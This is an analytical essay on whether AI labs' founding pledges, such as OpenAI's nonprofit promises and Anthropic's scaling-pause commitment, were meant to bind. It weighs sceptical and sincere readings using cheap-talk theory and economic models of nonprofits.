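# Whether AI Labs' Founding Pledges Were Ever Meant to Bind

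## The pledges, and what it means for one to bind

Several AI labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, began with public promises about their own conduct. OpenAI's founders promised a nonprofit, and some years later Anthropic's leaders promised to hold back any model they could not make safe. A founding pledge is a public statement, made at or near a lab's start, about how the lab will be run or what it will refuse to do, and the term includes early charters and safety policies.

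Labs have since dropped or rewritten many of these pledges. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published grades for nine AI companies. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, a news report on the grades, described a voluntary safety system that "has begun eroding". Sceptics argue that nothing eroded, because founders made the pledges to hire idealistic researchers, attract donors and win public trust, and never expected the pledges to constrain them.

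### The main pledges, in date order

- January 2014: DeepMind, a London lab that set out to build human-level AI, sold itself to Google, for $600m according to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine account of the two companies. Its founders set two conditions, an ethics board to oversee the technology and a ban on military use. Google has never published the terms or named the board's members, and it now works with the military, as Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, pointed out to Axios.

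- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the announcement OpenAI (2015) added that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish, and that its patents, if any, "will be shared with the world". A nonprofit still controls OpenAI, but since 2019 a for-profit company has done most of the work. The early mission statements that Fortune (2026) collected from OpenAI's tax filings also included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities"; OpenAI cut that sentence in 2018, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

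- April 2018, the date that Willison (2026) gives for its first publication: the OpenAI Charter. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In the Charter OpenAI declared that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI still posts the Charter, but Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out a newer list that has no such promise in it.

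- March 2019: OpenAI created a capped-profit company, in which investors' returns had a ceiling and everything above it went to the nonprofit. For the first investors the ceiling was 100 times their money, so a stake of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) called itself "committed—legally and personally" to its mission, and in the same paragraph kept the right to "update our implementation as the world changes". The cap disappeared in October 2025, when all holders moved to ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and appoints the company's whole board.

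- 2021: Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The purpose in its 2021 certificate, which Willison (2026) quotes, was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Anthropic later changed the ending to "for the long term benefit of humanity", and that version still stands.

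- March 2023: Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's near equivalent of a PBC. By May 2024 the company had given up the status, without a public announcement. It now trades as SpaceXAI, the name that appears in Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

- September 2023: In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), which ties required safeguards to what a model can do, the company wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new ..." whenever its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 in favour of more flexible responses, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

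- September 2023: In Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company announced a body of five financially disinterested trustees who would choose a growing share of its directors, "ultimately, a majority of our Board". The Trust outlasted Anthropic's stock-market flotation, which Anthropic (2026) completed on 20 November 2026. Its reach has limits: Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reported that it elects three of seven directors outright and needs the consent of a board committee, which the founders will probably control, to seat a fourth.

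Legal form does not explain which pledges lasted. OpenAI wrote the profit cap into its agreements with investors, and xAI's status was a matter of corporate law, yet both are gone. OpenAI's promise to help a rival began as a plain statement of principle, and it is still on the company's website.

### Four questions in one phrase

People who argue over whether a lab meant its pledge to bind are often answering different questions. There are at least four:

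1. Did the founders intend to do what they said?
2. Did they intend others to hold them to it?
3. Did they build anything that would hold them?
4. Did they lead others to think that the pledge bound them?

An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Two friends, Ana and Boris, start a company that designs cheap water filters. They write on its website, "We will never patent our designs." Ana means it, but Boris expects to file patents as soon as they have something worth patenting, and he likes the sentence because it will attract good engineers. Neither wants outsiders to be able to enforce it. Then a foundation offers them a grant on condition that it receives any patent the company obtains, and they sign because they need the money. Meanwhile, an engineer reads the website and leaves a better-paid job to join them.

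Ana intended to keep the pledge and Boris did not, so the founders had no single intention. Neither meant to be accountable to anyone else, but their grant constrains them anyway, because the foundation will take any patent that Boris files. They have also led the engineer to think that the pledge binds them. Without the grant, each founder would be just as sincere or insincere as before, but nothing would stop Boris. If they had written "we have no plans to patent" instead, the engineer would have had much less to complain about, whatever either founder privately thought.

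The same distinctions apply to the real cases, beginning with sincerity. A person can honestly intend something in 2015 and decide against it in 2019 without having lied, and a founder can be firm about a goal while open about how to reach it. In a letter about its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders had adopted a mission and then chosen a charity as "the most effective vehicle" for it. If that is accurate, they could have meant what they said about benefiting humanity and still regarded the nonprofit form as replaceable. The 2015 announcement is harder to read that way, because it states that "the goal and the structure are right". Any claim about what the founders intended therefore has to specify whether it concerns the mission or the structure.

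A lab can also intend to do something without inviting others to insist on it. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks labs' safety practices, urged labs to keep explanations of their plans separate from binding commitments. A commitment gives other people grounds for complaint if the lab doesn't follow through, while an announced plan only informs them. For steps that would be costly and ineffective for one lab alone, AI Lab Watch suggested that the lab could commit to act if it gets assurance that all the other leading labs will too. Most of the pledges listed above had no such condition. The main exception is the Charter's offer to help a rival, though OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements".

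The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the plainest attempt to build something that would bind the founders. Anthropic wanted the Trust to be hard to undo but thought it unlikely that anyone would get such a design right the first time, so it included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Founders can also end up bound more tightly than they wished, as Boris was. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued roughly this about OpenAI, saying that the charitable purpose in its founding papers legally bound it and ruled out giving up nonprofit control. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's own suit over OpenAI's change of form, as Tabios (2026)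 reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Such a verdict settles only whether one plaintiff has a claim, which is narrower than any of the four questions.

The last question is what a pledge's audience could reasonably expect. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps "the most notable aspect" of its policy. Officials who read that had good reason to expect a pause if the conditions arose. Some observers were already warning against that inference. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought that Anthropic's wording might be technically true, but that people had taken it to mean the company would stop until its safety measures were good enough. The commenter thought this was unlikely.

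### The vocabulary of the dispute

Four terms, mostly from economics and law, help to sort the evidence.

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make and break without losing anything. Sincere and insincere speakers can both make it, so a listener cannot tell them apart by the words alone. Cheap talk need not be false. Ana meant her sentence about patents, even though it was cheap talk on the day she wrote it. A lab's pledge is more than cheap talk if staff resign or customers leave when the lab breaks it.

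A costly signal is an act that is worthwhile only for someone who means what they say. If Ana had turned down a lucrative offer from a firm that wanted to patent the filters, her engineers would have had evidence of her sincerity that they could not get from the website. A promise of future sacrifice does not qualify until someone makes the sacrifice. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but only giving it away would be a costly signal.

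A commitment device is an arrangement that makes it hard or expensive to go back on a decision later. The usual image is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. When Anthropic gave up its fixed trigger for a pause, one of its board members wrote that the new policy avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast," as quoted in Semafor. Unlike a costly signal, which is evidence about what someone wants, a commitment device works on people whatever they want, so the grant terms would stop Boris as surely as Ana.

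Reliance means acting because of a promise, for example by taking a job or giving money. The engineer who left a better-paid post relied on the website. A pledge that people relied on can matter morally, and sometimes legally, even if the person who made it was insincere and created no way to enforce it.

"Erosion" implies that the pledges were once firm. The text of the RSP has weakened, since the 2023 version contains an unconditional-sounding promise to pause and the 2026 version does not. But a restraint on Anthropic's conduct has weakened only if the text was restraining anyone. Other words carry their own assumptions. Announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) called the RSP a "voluntary framework" that it was "updating", which is how one talks about a plan. Many outsiders speak of broken commitments, as Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some of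 them now regard any lab's safety commitments as worthless. Calling the pledges marketing assumes the sceptic's conclusion. People on every side can accept "dropped", "rewritten" and "kept" as descriptions of what happened.

Sceptics hold that the founders made the pledges to hire staff, raise money and win public trust, and always meant to stay free to depart from them. Defenders reply that the founders meant what they said, and changed course when the work cost more and rivals put more pressure on them than they had expected. Others hold that the founders' private intentions matter much less than either side supposes, because a pledge binds through the expectations it creates among employees, donors and the public.

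## The sceptical view: pledges as tools for hiring, fundraising and public trust

The sceptics' case begins with a shortage of researchers. In 2015 Google already had what the journalist Karen Hao calls "a monopoly on a lot of top AI research talent". In the Democracy Now! interview *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, Hao said Altman was late to the field and could not compete on capital, so he needed another way to recruit people and win public goodwill. On her account, he found it in the nonprofit form and "a really compelling mission". Her interviewer called this a gimmick, but Hao did not use that word.

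Sought-after researchers could choose where to work, and a rich employer would win any contest over salary. Altman could offer them a promise to work for humanity, without shareholders, which Google could not easily match. The founders also discussed recruitment in their private messages. The same promise could attract donors, who need another reason to give when they will get no shares. It could also earn goodwill, and officials may see less need to regulate a company that appears to restrain itself.

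### Who holds this view, and how far they go

Hao's claim is about why Altman picked a nonprofit, and she does not say in the interview that he planned to abandon it. She does say that in 2019, when she spent three days inside the company, OpenAI professed transparency but was highly secretive, and professed to have no commercial intent although it had just taken $1 billion from Microsoft. According to the publisher of *Empire of AI* (2025), her book on the company, she thought at first that "they were the good guys". She told Big Think that many Silicon Valley companies cultivate a sense of mission but that OpenAI "took it to a different level". Her observations date from four years after the launch, so they are consistent with founders who had changed their minds as well as founders who never meant what they pledged.

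Hao also points to a 2013 blog post in which Altman quoted a saying that the most successful people build religions, and added that the best way to build one seemed to be to build a company. The post is good evidence that Altman had thought about how belief motivates people, but poor evidence that he didn't share the belief, since founders of religions are often believers themselves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, is harsher about the pledges' worth. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026, he wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the Responsible Scaling Policy. He had called the policy empty, and he asked people to judge his cynicism by how things end up. This is a forecast about how labs will behave, and someone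 who thought every founder honest could make it too if they expected competition to defeat honest intentions.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks that the original policy was obviously unworkable given Anthropic's aims, and that senior employees who described it as binding gained "social license" to work there. He doubts that anyone deceived those employees, because they helped draft the policy.

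When a company talks about safety to look more careful than it is, critics often call it safety-washing, after greenwashing. Remmelt Ellen, who complained to the careers charity 80,000 Hours about its listing of jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, used the term "align-washing". Ellen worried that the labs would use their safety research to look responsible, and so avoid stricter rules and attract more idealistic engineers. The complaint was about research programmes, but a written pledge could have the same effects for less money.

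Hao told Democracy Now! that Musk feels he got nothing in return after Altman used his name and money to set up OpenAI. Of all these complaints, Musk's comes closest to a charge of bad faith from the start.

The sceptical view therefore has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, founders knew when they made a pledge that they would not keep it. In the weak version, they never considered whether they would. Boris, the founder in the earlier example who expected to patent his water filters, fits the strong version. He would fit the weak one if he had written the same sentence without ever thinking about patents. In that case he would not have lied, since he would not have believed the sentence was false. It would also be hard to accuse him of promissory fraud, which means making a promise one does not intend to keep in order to get someone to act on it, but the engineer who took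 a pay cut to join him would be no better off than in the strong version.

Hao's account of 2015 is consistent with either version, and also with a sincere founder who noticed that his ideals helped with hiring. Yudkowsky's forecast does not depend on either version being true.

### When costless words carry information

Both versions treat founding pledges as cheap talk. Economists have worked out when such talk is uninformative, but it can sometimes be quite informative.

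*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability while the employer does not. The employer has one demanding job and one easy job. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she will tell the truth, because putting her in the wrong job would hurt both her and the employer. The employer can therefore believe her, even though she gives up nothing by making the claim. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor performance closely, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She will say she is able in either case, so the employer learns nothing.

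Often interests overlap only in part. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) found that the better-informed side will then reveal only a rough range in which the truth lies. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the message can convey.

A numerical version, adapted from one that Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, sets out for students at MIT, makes this easier to see. Say that a lab's real devotion to safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Recruits want to trust the lab exactly as much as it deserves. The lab wants them to overrate it by a fixed amount, b. Messages can then sort labs into ranges only if the boundaries between the ranges obey a rule:

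next boundary = 2 × this boundary − previous boundary + 4b

Suppose each lab wants recruits to think its score is b points higher than it is, where b is 10, and a scale from 0 to 100 is split into two ranges. The rule puts the boundary between them at 30. Recruits who hear "we are in the low range" assume the average, 15, and recruits who hear "we are in the high range" assume 65. A lab whose true score is 30 wants recruits to think 40, and both messages miss that by 25 points, so it has no preference. Labs below 30 prefer the low message, because the high one would overshoot too far, and labs above 30 prefer the high message. Recruits therefore learn something from the message, even though a lab could send either one without penalty. But if b rises to 25, the boundary falls to 0 and only one range is left, so every lab sends the same message and recruits learn nothing from it.

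Hiring looks worse than that from a recruit's point of view. A lab usually wants good researchers to join no matter how devoted it is to safety, just as Sally wanted the better-paid job. Wolitzky gives this as a case in which no costless message can be informative, because the sender always wants the receiver to say yes. Economists call the result a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores the message and the sender has no reason to choose it carefully.

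Despite this result, recruits can still learn something from what a lab tells them. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants to sell one of them and earns the same from either. The seller can therefore credibly say which is better, and in his example this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same logic, recruits can probably believe a lab that says it is a better place for theory than for engineering, but they have less reason to believe one that says it is a better place than it looks.

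Farrell and Rabin add two tests for statements about what the speaker will do. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. A pledge to pause fails this test because a lab that doesn't intend to pause also wants people to think it will. A statement is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. A pledge passes this test if the researchers who join because of it would leave when the lab broke it, so the result depends on the audience.

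### Putting a price on a broken pledge

An example with invented numbers shows how a pledge can save a lab money on hiring. Eighty founders each start a lab with fifty researchers. Forty of the founders will keep a pledge and forty will break it once it gets in the way, but recruits cannot tell them apart. A researcher who was certain the pledge would hold would accept $200,000 less over the lab's first few years, so a pledge that everyone believed would save a lab $10 million. Researchers who think it has an even chance of holding accept half that cut, which saves the lab $5 million compared with making no pledge.

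Suppose breaking the pledge costs a lab $4 million in resignations and bad publicity. If all eighty founders pledge, recruits give each pledge an even chance of being sincere, and every lab saves $5 million. An insincere founder who later breaks the pledge is still $1 million ahead, so he pledges. The sincere founders pledge too, so a recruit learns nothing from a pledge about whether the founder is sincere.

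If the cost rises to $8 million, some insincere founders stay silent, because if every founder pledged, the insincere ones would save $5 million and lose $8 million. But if all the insincere founders stayed silent, recruits would believe every pledge completely, and a false one would save $10 million. The result is that ten insincere founders pledge alongside the forty sincere ones. Recruits then put the chance of sincerity at 80%, so a pledge saves $8 million and an insincere founder does equally well by pledging or staying silent.

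At a cost of $12 million no insincere founder pledges, since even complete belief is worth only $10 million.

| Cost of breaking the pledge | Who pledges | Chance that a pledge is sincere | Saving on pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | All 80 founders | 50% | $5 million |
| $8 million | 40 sincere, 10 insincere | 80% | $8 million |
| $12 million | 40 sincere | 100% | $10 million |

The profit a founder could make by breaking the pledge does not change these results, because an insincere founder who never pledged could make the same profit. But a founder who sincerely expected to keep a pledge in the first year may find in the fifth that keeping it means giving up $1 billion. Recruits with enough foresight would also take that possibility into account.

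Donors face much the same problem as recruits, except that they cannot resign. Once the money is spent, a donor can withhold the next gift or go to court. The public has even less leverage unless officials or customers act for it. A lab that breaks a pledge can therefore face serious consequences from one audience and almost none from another.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper in economic theory, treats pure cheap talk and fully verifiable claims as the two ends of a continuum. Founding pledges fall at different points on it. A sentence on a website is close to cheap talk, while OpenAI's profit cap was some way from it because it was a contract term.

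### What people will give up for a mission

The sceptics' argument also depends on pledges being worth real money to an employer. Decent evidence supports this, though most of it comes from outside AI.

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern asked whether scientists accept lower salaries from employers that let them take part in open science. Comparing salaries across different people is misleading because the ablest scientists tend to get both better pay and more freedom. Stern therefore compared the offers that each person received from several employers, a method Williams (2015) explains in the lecture slides *Scientific workforce*. Stern collected 164 offers to 66 biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral jobs and had more than one offer. For each offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication,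 and whether the recruit could continue existing research.

Across the whole group, more scientific jobs paid more. But when Stern compared the offers each person received, the more scientific jobs paid less, even with academic posts left out. The sample is small, and the method assumes that employers more open to science were not also more attractive in ways Stern didn't measure, a problem he tried to guard against in designing his survey.

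This is close to OpenAI's 2015 promise to encourage publishing. But a researcher can find out within months whether an employer blocks papers, while nobody can check that quickly whether a lab will keep a promise to halt development at some future danger point. Stern's evidence on biologists therefore applies better to pledges of openness than to pledges of restraint.

Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein took Stern's result as the starting point for a model of research, which Williams also sets out. Scientists in the model dislike working on a strategy that they would not have chosen. An employer that keeps the right to direct them must pay

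R + (1 − α)z

where R is what they could earn elsewhere, z is the extra pay that makes up for an unwelcome assignment, and α is the chance that the strategy they prefer is also the commercially practical one. With R at $100,000, z at $50,000 and α at 0.6, a firm pays $120,000. A university, which has committed itself in advance to leaving scientists free, pays $100,000. The cheaper labour matters most in the early stages of a line of research, when any payoff is distant and uncertain. Near the end, the power to put everyone on the profitable task is worth the higher wages.

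A founder with no ideals could take this as advice to start as an open nonprofit and become a company once products were within reach. OpenAI's history roughly follows that pattern. In the model, though, universities can hire scientists at a discount because the scientists can count on their freedom. Sceptics think a lab got the same discount by only sounding committed, and kept the power to change course.

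Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran experiments on job seekers who did not know they were in a study. In one, she posed as a firm on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, and asked 434 workers for the lowest payment they would take for a one-minute job. Those who first read about the firm's gifts to charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the rest asked for 15.8 cents, a gap of 11% that falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect approval records. Without the message, they wanted about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium.

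Burbano's other experiment is closer to a founding pledge. A real start-up advertised data-entry work on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers, and 79 people bid. About half had read a short statement that the company sought to have "a positive impact on the broader community and on the environment". The statement gave no figures and described no programme. Those who read it bid $73.10 on average, 44% less than the $130.59 average among the others. A few very high bids account for part of this gap, which shrank to about $33 when she dropped the most extreme bids and adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The statement also promised excellent customer service, and she could not separate the effect of that promise from the effect of the rest.

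A mission can also attract more applicants. In another field experiment, reported in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, telling job seekers about an employer's good works raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% rise in wages.

Jobs that last a minute or a few days differ greatly from a career in AI research, where candidates have more at stake and more time to ask questions. The pay that OpenAI's first employees turned down elsewhere is better evidence of how much they valued its mission. Still, under the theory of cheap talk, the Elance bidders should have ignored the statement because any company could have posted it, yet they seem to have lowered their prices. Trust may explain why. In Burbano's survey of the Mechanical Turk workers, nearly half of those who read about the charitable giving took it as a sign that the employer was trustworthy,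 and those who did tended to ask for less pay. Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less, and doubt one another less, than game theory suggests they should.

This both strengthens and weakens the sceptics' case. If recruits are trusting, an empty pledge saves more money than in the example of the eighty labs, so an insincere founder has a stronger motive to make one. But if people generally lie less than their incentives would lead them to, founders presumably do too.

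### Why usefulness is not enough

The main objection to the sceptical argument is that a pledge can help with hiring and still be sincere. In the example where breaking a pledge cost $4 million, sincere and insincere founders saved the same amount on pay. Learning that a pledge helped a lab to recruit therefore doesn't change the odds that its founder was honest. People who start something difficult for idealistic reasons need colleagues who share their ideals, and the obvious way to find them is to say what those ideals are. Hospices, for example, mention their purpose in job advertisements, and few people doubt their sincerity because of it.

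Hiring idealists is also risky for a founder who plans to break the lab's pledge. Employees who accepted lower pay because of the pledge are the most likely to resign or talk to journalists when the lab breaks it, so a scheming founder would be safer hiring people who never cared about it. A sceptic can reply that a new lab in 2015 could not afford to match Google's salaries for those people, and that an unreflective founder would not have thought so far ahead.

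Sceptics need evidence that would have been different if the founders had been sincere. For the strong version of the sceptical view, the best evidence would be private statements that contradicted a pledge when the founders made it, or preparations to abandon it before circumstances had changed. A founder's doubts three years later are much weaker evidence.

The terms founders chose are also evidence of whether they meant to be bound. When founders could break a pledge with little penalty, the sincere founders in the example saved only $5 million, because recruits could not distinguish them from the rest. They would have saved $10 million if they could have made the penalty large enough. A sincere founder therefore has a financial reason, as well as any moral one, to accept binding terms. Turning down a workable way to do so counts somewhat in the sceptics' favour. It isn't decisive, because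 binding terms can also commit a lab to a mistake, and because recruits who already believe the pledge on the website will not accept a further pay cut in return for a contract.

The weak version is harder to test because it claims that founders never considered what keeping their pledges would require. Evidence against it might include an estimate of what a pledge could demand, or a decision about who would judge whether its conditions had been met. Missing records prove little, as people think about many things without writing them down. But the weak version implies that when keeping a pledge came to require a sacrifice, the founders would have argued over whether to honour it as though the question were new.

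Timing might help to separate the sceptics' account from its rivals. If pledges were mainly for hiring, labs would be likely to drop them once they could attract people in other ways, whereas if founders meant them but underestimated how hard they would be to keep, labs would be likely to drop them when keeping them became hard. Success tends to bring both changes at once, because a lab that has raised $1 billion can pay higher salaries but must also answer to investors who expect a return. Cases where only one of these changes has happened are more informative. Sceptics would find it hard to explain a lab that kept a burdensome pledge it no longer needed for recruiting, or one that gave up a pledge its recruits still cared about.

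## The view that the founders meant what they said

People who think the founders were honest still disagree about what they promised. Suppose Ana wrote "We will never patent our designs" and meant it. Five years later, she files a patent because a rival is about to patent something similar and shut her out. Two of her friends agree that she didn't lie. One says she made a real promise and broke it under pressure. The other says she only ever cared about providing cheap clean water, and that it would be foolish to keep refusing patents once doing so no longer served that goal.

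Defenders of the AI labs divide in the same way. Some give an erosion account, in which the founders sincerely committed themselves to particular means, such as nonprofit form, openness or a readiness to pause, and gave them up when they became hard to keep. Others give an ends-only account, in which the founders committed themselves to a goal, such as AI that benefits everyone, and always regarded the means as open to change. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has defended revising the company's safety policy on similar grounds. If the ends-only account is right, "erosion" is the wrong word, because the founders never committed themselves to the means that later changed.

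### Giving way when costs rose

The erosion account can be true even if no one stopped caring. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how a company can end up polluting even though its shareholders dislike pollution. A bidder offers a high price for the company, planning to raise profits by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who want to keep control anticipate such a bid and start polluting first. Hart and Zingales called this process amoral drift.

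OpenAI and Anthropic both limited their shareholders' power, which ought to have blocked pressure from shareholders. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the pressure can come from others with a stake in future profits, especially scarce researchers who hold equity and the big technology companies that supply computing power. When OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in 2023, Microsoft and the staff got him back within days.

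Costs did rise. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI's success in the video game Dota 2 in 2017 convinced the founders that they needed far more computing power. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, raised about $50 million from charitable donors. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion, about 260 times as much.

The 2019 profit cap also fits this account. Founders who had never cared about limiting profit could have offered investors an ordinary company, which would have been easier to sell. However, the cap may also have helped to calm the staff.

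The erosion account has more trouble with how much of this the founders could have foreseen. They knew in 2015 that Google was far richer, and Musk questioned the nonprofit structure in an email before the launch. In its own timeline of the dispute, OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars. If that is accurate, the founders were sincere but badly underestimated how much money they would need. If they had not thought about the amount at all, their case is close to the weak version of the sceptical view, in which founders never considered whether they would keep a pledge.

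### The defence that nobody promised a permanent nonprofit

At the trial, OpenAI argued that its founding pledges covered only its goals, not how it would pursue them. Its lawyer William Savitt told jurors there was no record of a promise to Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit forever or open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Altman testified that none of the founders had promised Musk they would never pursue a for-profit subsidiary. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that he also argued a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI. The jury didn't have to decide whether he was right, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

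Savitt's denial is narrower than it sounds. A restaurant can put up a sign calling itself vegetarian without promising never to serve meat. Its customers can't complain if it changes the menu years later and takes down the sign, but they can if it serves meat while the sign is up. Someone who donated the money for the kitchen might reasonably expect more. OpenAI's 2015 announcement never used the word "charity", as Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* points out, but it described a nonprofit and gave no hint that this was temporary.

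Musk treated the structure as partly negotiable. He had testified that OpenAI would not be violating its agreements as long as it capped investors' profits. When Savitt pressed him, he replied, "It depends on how high the cap is," and added that with a "super high" cap OpenAI would really be a for-profit, Fortune (2026) reported. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that the founders, including Musk, had decided they needed a for-profit to attract talent and money, but fell out over who would control it. So by 2017 several founders saw the nonprofit as replaceable, though they may have thought otherwise in 2015.

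### Why an honest founder might choose a nonprofit

Even founders who cared only about the goal needed a reason to choose a legal form that would prevent them from selling shares. A nonprofit may make a profit, but it can't pay it out to the people who control it. In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that this ban is useful where buyers can't judge what they are getting, a problem he called contract failure.

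*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) summarises one of his main examples, nursing homes. Residents are often too frail to assess their care or complain about it, and an insurer often pays the bill. An owner who can keep any savings has more reason to skimp on care than the manager of a nonprofit does. Donors and recruits at an AI lab are in a similar position to the residents, since they cannot tell how carefully the lab will handle a technology that nobody has built yet.

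Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) modeled this idea in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. A founder picks a legal form, takes the customers' money, and only then decides how good the product will be. Customers can't sue over poor quality, because no court can verify it. Cutting quality saves money, but it may also give the founder a guilty conscience or a worse reputation. In a nonprofit, she can enjoy the savings only as perks, such as nicer offices or shorter days, which she values less than money.

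In an invented example, the founder of a nursing home could cut yearly costs from $900,000 to $800,000 by dismissing a nurse, but she would pay $60,000 to avoid the guilt. If she owns the home, she gains $100,000 in cash, which outweighs the guilt, so she dismisses the nurse. If the home is a nonprofit, she can take the savings only as perks, which she values at 50 cents on the dollar. The savings are then worth only $50,000 to her, so she keeps the nurse.

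Families can work this out too, so they will pay a total of $1 million a year if they expect the nurse to stay and $880,000 if they don't. As an owner, the founder makes $80,000, which is worth $20,000 to her after accounting for her guilt. At a nonprofit, she has $100,000 left over for perks, which is worth $50,000 to her, so she does better by giving up her right to the profits.

This result holds even if she isn't kind, because the $60,000 could be the damage to her reputation. Glaeser and Shleifer stress that a completely self-interested founder may choose a nonprofit. They also found that, under most conditions, the form appeals more to founders who care more about quality, and they suggest that it can signal altruism to people who can't otherwise see it. Someone already known to be good would not need the signal, and they remark that Mother Teresa could presumably have reassured everyone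 even if she had run a for-profit firm. OpenAI's choice of a nonprofit in 2015 is therefore some evidence of sincerity, but founders who only wanted larger donations and cheaper researchers also had reason to choose one.

Donors need the protection more than customers do because they can't take their money back. In the model, a gift to a for-profit firm doesn't improve quality, because the owner wants the next dollar just as much. In a nonprofit, each additional perk is less appealing than the last, so each gift makes cutting corners a little less tempting. Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that the need for donations is probably the most important reason to prefer nonprofit status. OpenAI began with donors and no product, and Musk gave $38 million of its early money.

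The same model explains why a founder might later want to abandon the nonprofit form. If the nursing home's fees rose by $200,000 under either legal form, the owner of a for-profit home would end up with $220,000 after subtracting for guilt, while the head of a nonprofit would get perks worth $150,000 to her. A founder gives up more by staying nonprofit as profits grow, and Glaeser and Shleifer thought very profitable firms were unlikely to be nonprofits. OpenAI's history fits this prediction well.

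But the promise is worthless if the founder can easily give up nonprofit status. Suppose she could collect $1 million from families who trusted a nonprofit, convert the home into a company, and dismiss the nurse. She would be $140,000 better off, even after accounting for her guilt. Families who expected this would pay only $880,000. Glaeser and Shleifer considered nonprofit status "a pretty credible commitment" because American law restricted what a converted firm could do with the profits.

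If OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit to reassure donors and recruits, they needed those people to believe it would last, and could hardly also have wanted them to see it as provisional. This is awkward for the ends-only account. A defender can fairly reply that some of the reassurance survived, because the nonprofit never gave up control and still owns a large stake, but this reply concedes that the nonprofit form mattered.

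*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, disputes the theory and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. Hwang and Lund point out that foundations control companies that make beer, furniture and car parts, which buyers can easily judge for themselves. They think a nonprofit's purpose is part of the explanation, because it motivates managers and staff, and that people believe in the purpose when the organisation gives up profit for it. If they are right, a founder who wants devoted researchers has a practical reason to sacrifice profit where the researchers can see it.

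### What the founders believed before they had a lab to promote

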